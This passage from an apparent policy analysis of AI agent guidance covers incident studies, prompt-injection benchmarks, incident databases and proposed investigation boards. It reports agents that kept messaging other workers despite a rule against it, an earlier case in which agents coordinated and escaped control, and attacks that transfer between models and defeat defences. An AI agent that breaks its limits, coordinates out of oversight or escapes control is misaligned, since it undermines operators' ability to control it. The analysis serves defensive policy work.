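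The researchers then ran 100 agents under a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 without a key still posted messages. These runs also included a sentence about scoring, so the share isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. This suggests that restricting agents' communication channels, as the October practices recommend, deserves much more trust than instructing agents to stay within limits.

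The recreation also shows how tests can fail to reproduce parts of real use. It covered only the agents' decision to coordinate, because the escape that followed depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that the researchers could not rebuild offline.

A second difficulty is that agents' behaviour changes when companies release new models. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. Only older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents, including a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. An authority that wrote a rule to prevent that transfer would be guarding against an error the study's current models no longer made. But the five main models still caused harm in roughly half to three quarters of runs that involved a malicious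 or altered tool.

The models tested in recent research give a rough idea of how quickly AI models change. In December 2025, GPT-5 was the hardest model to fool in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). By July 2026, *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, covered GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6. In September, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reported attacks on GPT-6-Luna. Over those nine months, the NCSC issued one edition of Cyber Essentials, and NIST released one draft of its OT guide.

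Official advice on agents came out more often, with a post on prompt injection in December, the joint advice in May and the interim advice in August, but none of these texts replaced an earlier one. Counting version numbers is also a crude measure because it does not show how much behaviour changed. Agents can also change without a new model. Wang and colleagues attributed 21 of their 199 incidents to tools or packages that were malicious or had changed after approval.

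Quick revision matters more for some advice than for other advice. A rule that an agent should not hold the password to a live database applies to any model, but a filter that catches today's hostile instructions may need constant updating. Authorities could keep the lasting advice in a stable document and the rest in one they can change quickly, much as the NCSC changes its cloud advice without rewriting the 14 principles.

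### Failed tests carry over better than passed ones

An attack that works on one model often works on others. *It's a TRAP!* took the tasks on which an attack had beaten GPT-5 and tried those attacks on other models, where they succeeded 82.5% of the time on average. But many attacks that had beaten weaker models failed against GPT-5.

A larger study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), found a similar pattern in a public competition. The organisers ran 2,679 selected attacks on every model. Only 44 worked against Claude Opus 4.5, and those 44 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks can also carry over to a different task. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), hidden instructions that people had written to trick an email assistant worked on a coding agent 37% of the time.

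Good results are less durable. The attacks in *GPT-Red* succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, which is progress against known attacks. But in *Climbing the Hill*, an attacking model trained against one target could also beat models it had not trained on, and it got past a published defence built to resist attackers who adapt.

An authority can therefore say with some confidence that a defence has failed, but a model's resistance to last year's attacks isn't enough to certify it as safe. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' results. In the main runs, 11 of their 12 replications devoted to prompt injection caused no harm, but a replay mostly repeats the recorded attack, whereas a real attacker can reword it until it works.

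Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, and an agent might run on several successive models in that time. A certificate for agents could require a new test whenever the model changes. Running Wang and colleagues' replications on another model costs between $0.54 and $47, much less than the £320 price of the cheapest Cyber Essentials certificate in 2025. The replications would catch repeats of known accidents but reveal little about how an agent handles new attacks, so the certificate would also have to cover the controls around the model.

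### What the incident databases leave out

Guidance writers need to know how much harm comes from accidents and how much from attacks, because the evidence supports faster progress on accidents. Several public collections of incidents might help, but their definitions of an incident differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how agents fail the people they work with, drew on the two general collections in the table's first rows. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate list for agents.

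| Collection | Records | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC | 2,249 | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation |
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 | AI incidents of all kinds |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 | Agent failures that arose in dealings with people |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Public disclosures involving agents, including attacks that researchers only demonstrated |
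| Wang and colleagues | 199 | Verified incidents that an agent's own action caused |

The two incident collections built specifically for agents differ on the main source of harm. In Wang and colleagues' set, 86% of the incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker. The closest comparable group in Kumar and colleagues' set contains 81 harmful events in which a generative AI system acted. Of those, 34 (42%) had no attacker and 44 were attacks in real use.

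Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group and left out incidents that a malicious owner caused. An authority would put accidents first if it used one list, but might start with attackers if it used the other.

Neither list shows how common these events are. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry records what people disclosed and can't be used to estimate failure rates. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main group. They declare a conflict of interest because they work for a company that sells security products for agents. Wang and colleagues' count of eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but wider use and more press attention could have contributed.

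The records also lack the information that guidance authors need most. For 390 of the 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources about whether security controls had worked. Least privilege is the measure that the six agencies stressed most, but the field for an agent's access to its tools is blank in all 487 records, so nobody can use the registry to check whether agents with narrower permissions cause less harm.

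News reports can also be wrong about the cause of an incident. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking better sources, and two more conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

### Who investigates an agent incident

Better records would have to come from the companies that run the agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that existing reporting schemes cover AI systems in general and need substantial changes for agents. The paper proposes recording what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated, and what it communicated to other agents. An investigator could check the memory record to see whether someone had planted a false instruction days before the agent acted on it.

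These details would also help sort incidents under the October definitions, which depend on whether an attacker directed the agent. But the company that holds the logs usually decides what to publish. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

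Eight days later, Senator Ed Markey's bill proposed another solution, a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson, the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also examine near misses and not assign legal fault. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no party could hold more than three seats.

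The design addresses several weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but its scope looks narrower than the problem. The proposed board would review agent-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not a federal agency, so its case might qualify only under the board's separate power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain. The Claude model that submitted visa forms to a federal website did not hack it, so that case might also fall outside the board's reviews of hacks.

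The bipartisan House bill for a review board inside CISA takes a different approach. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents in federal use.

Support for some kind of legislation may be growing. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety were Republicans. The White House still opposed regulating AI. Even if Congress passed such a bill in 2027, the board would need time to appoint members and settle its methods, so its first findings would probably come too late for the first formal British guidance on agents.

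### Signs of maturity

Four signs would show that guidance on agents had moved beyond its first stage.

| Sign | Example from older guidance | Agent guidance in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn advice | CESG dropped forced password changes in 2015 | None |
| A baseline that assessors can check | Cyber Essentials | None specific to agents |
| Measured effects | Studies of Cyber Essentials, with the weaknesses already described | Laboratory tests only |
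| Stated reasons for changes | IASME's explanations of new editions | Partial; the NCSC linked its August advice to recent incidents |

The first advice the agencies drop could be the May rule that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. The NCSC already gives advice on higher-risk agents, and many organisations probably ignore the rule. The agencies could replace it with a test of whether a task is suitable, such as whether the organisation can undo the agent's worst mistake. The formal guidance the NCSC is preparing would be a natural place to do this. If the rule disappears without explanation, readers won't know whether the agencies found it wrong or just impractical.

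A baseline could arrive sooner than a full reference guide, because assessors would not have to judge the model itself. They could check that an agent has no password to systems it doesn't need, that its network connections are off by default, that a person must approve actions nobody can undo, and that staff can cut off the agent at once. The official texts already include all of these measures. The European Standard for AI security, EN 304 223, covers AI systems in general and could be a starting point.

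Congress might make the last of those measures compulsory for the largest developers. Lieu's bill would let DHS order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, so most organisations that use agents would still have only voluntary advice.

Effects in real use will be the hardest sign to achieve. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could help, because they can count the tasks their own agents perform. They could report control incidents per million tasks, with and without a particular control. But careful customers would be more likely to turn the control on, which is the same problem that weakens the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials. A developer could avoid this by switching the control on for a random half of its own low-risk tasks and comparing the two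 halves.
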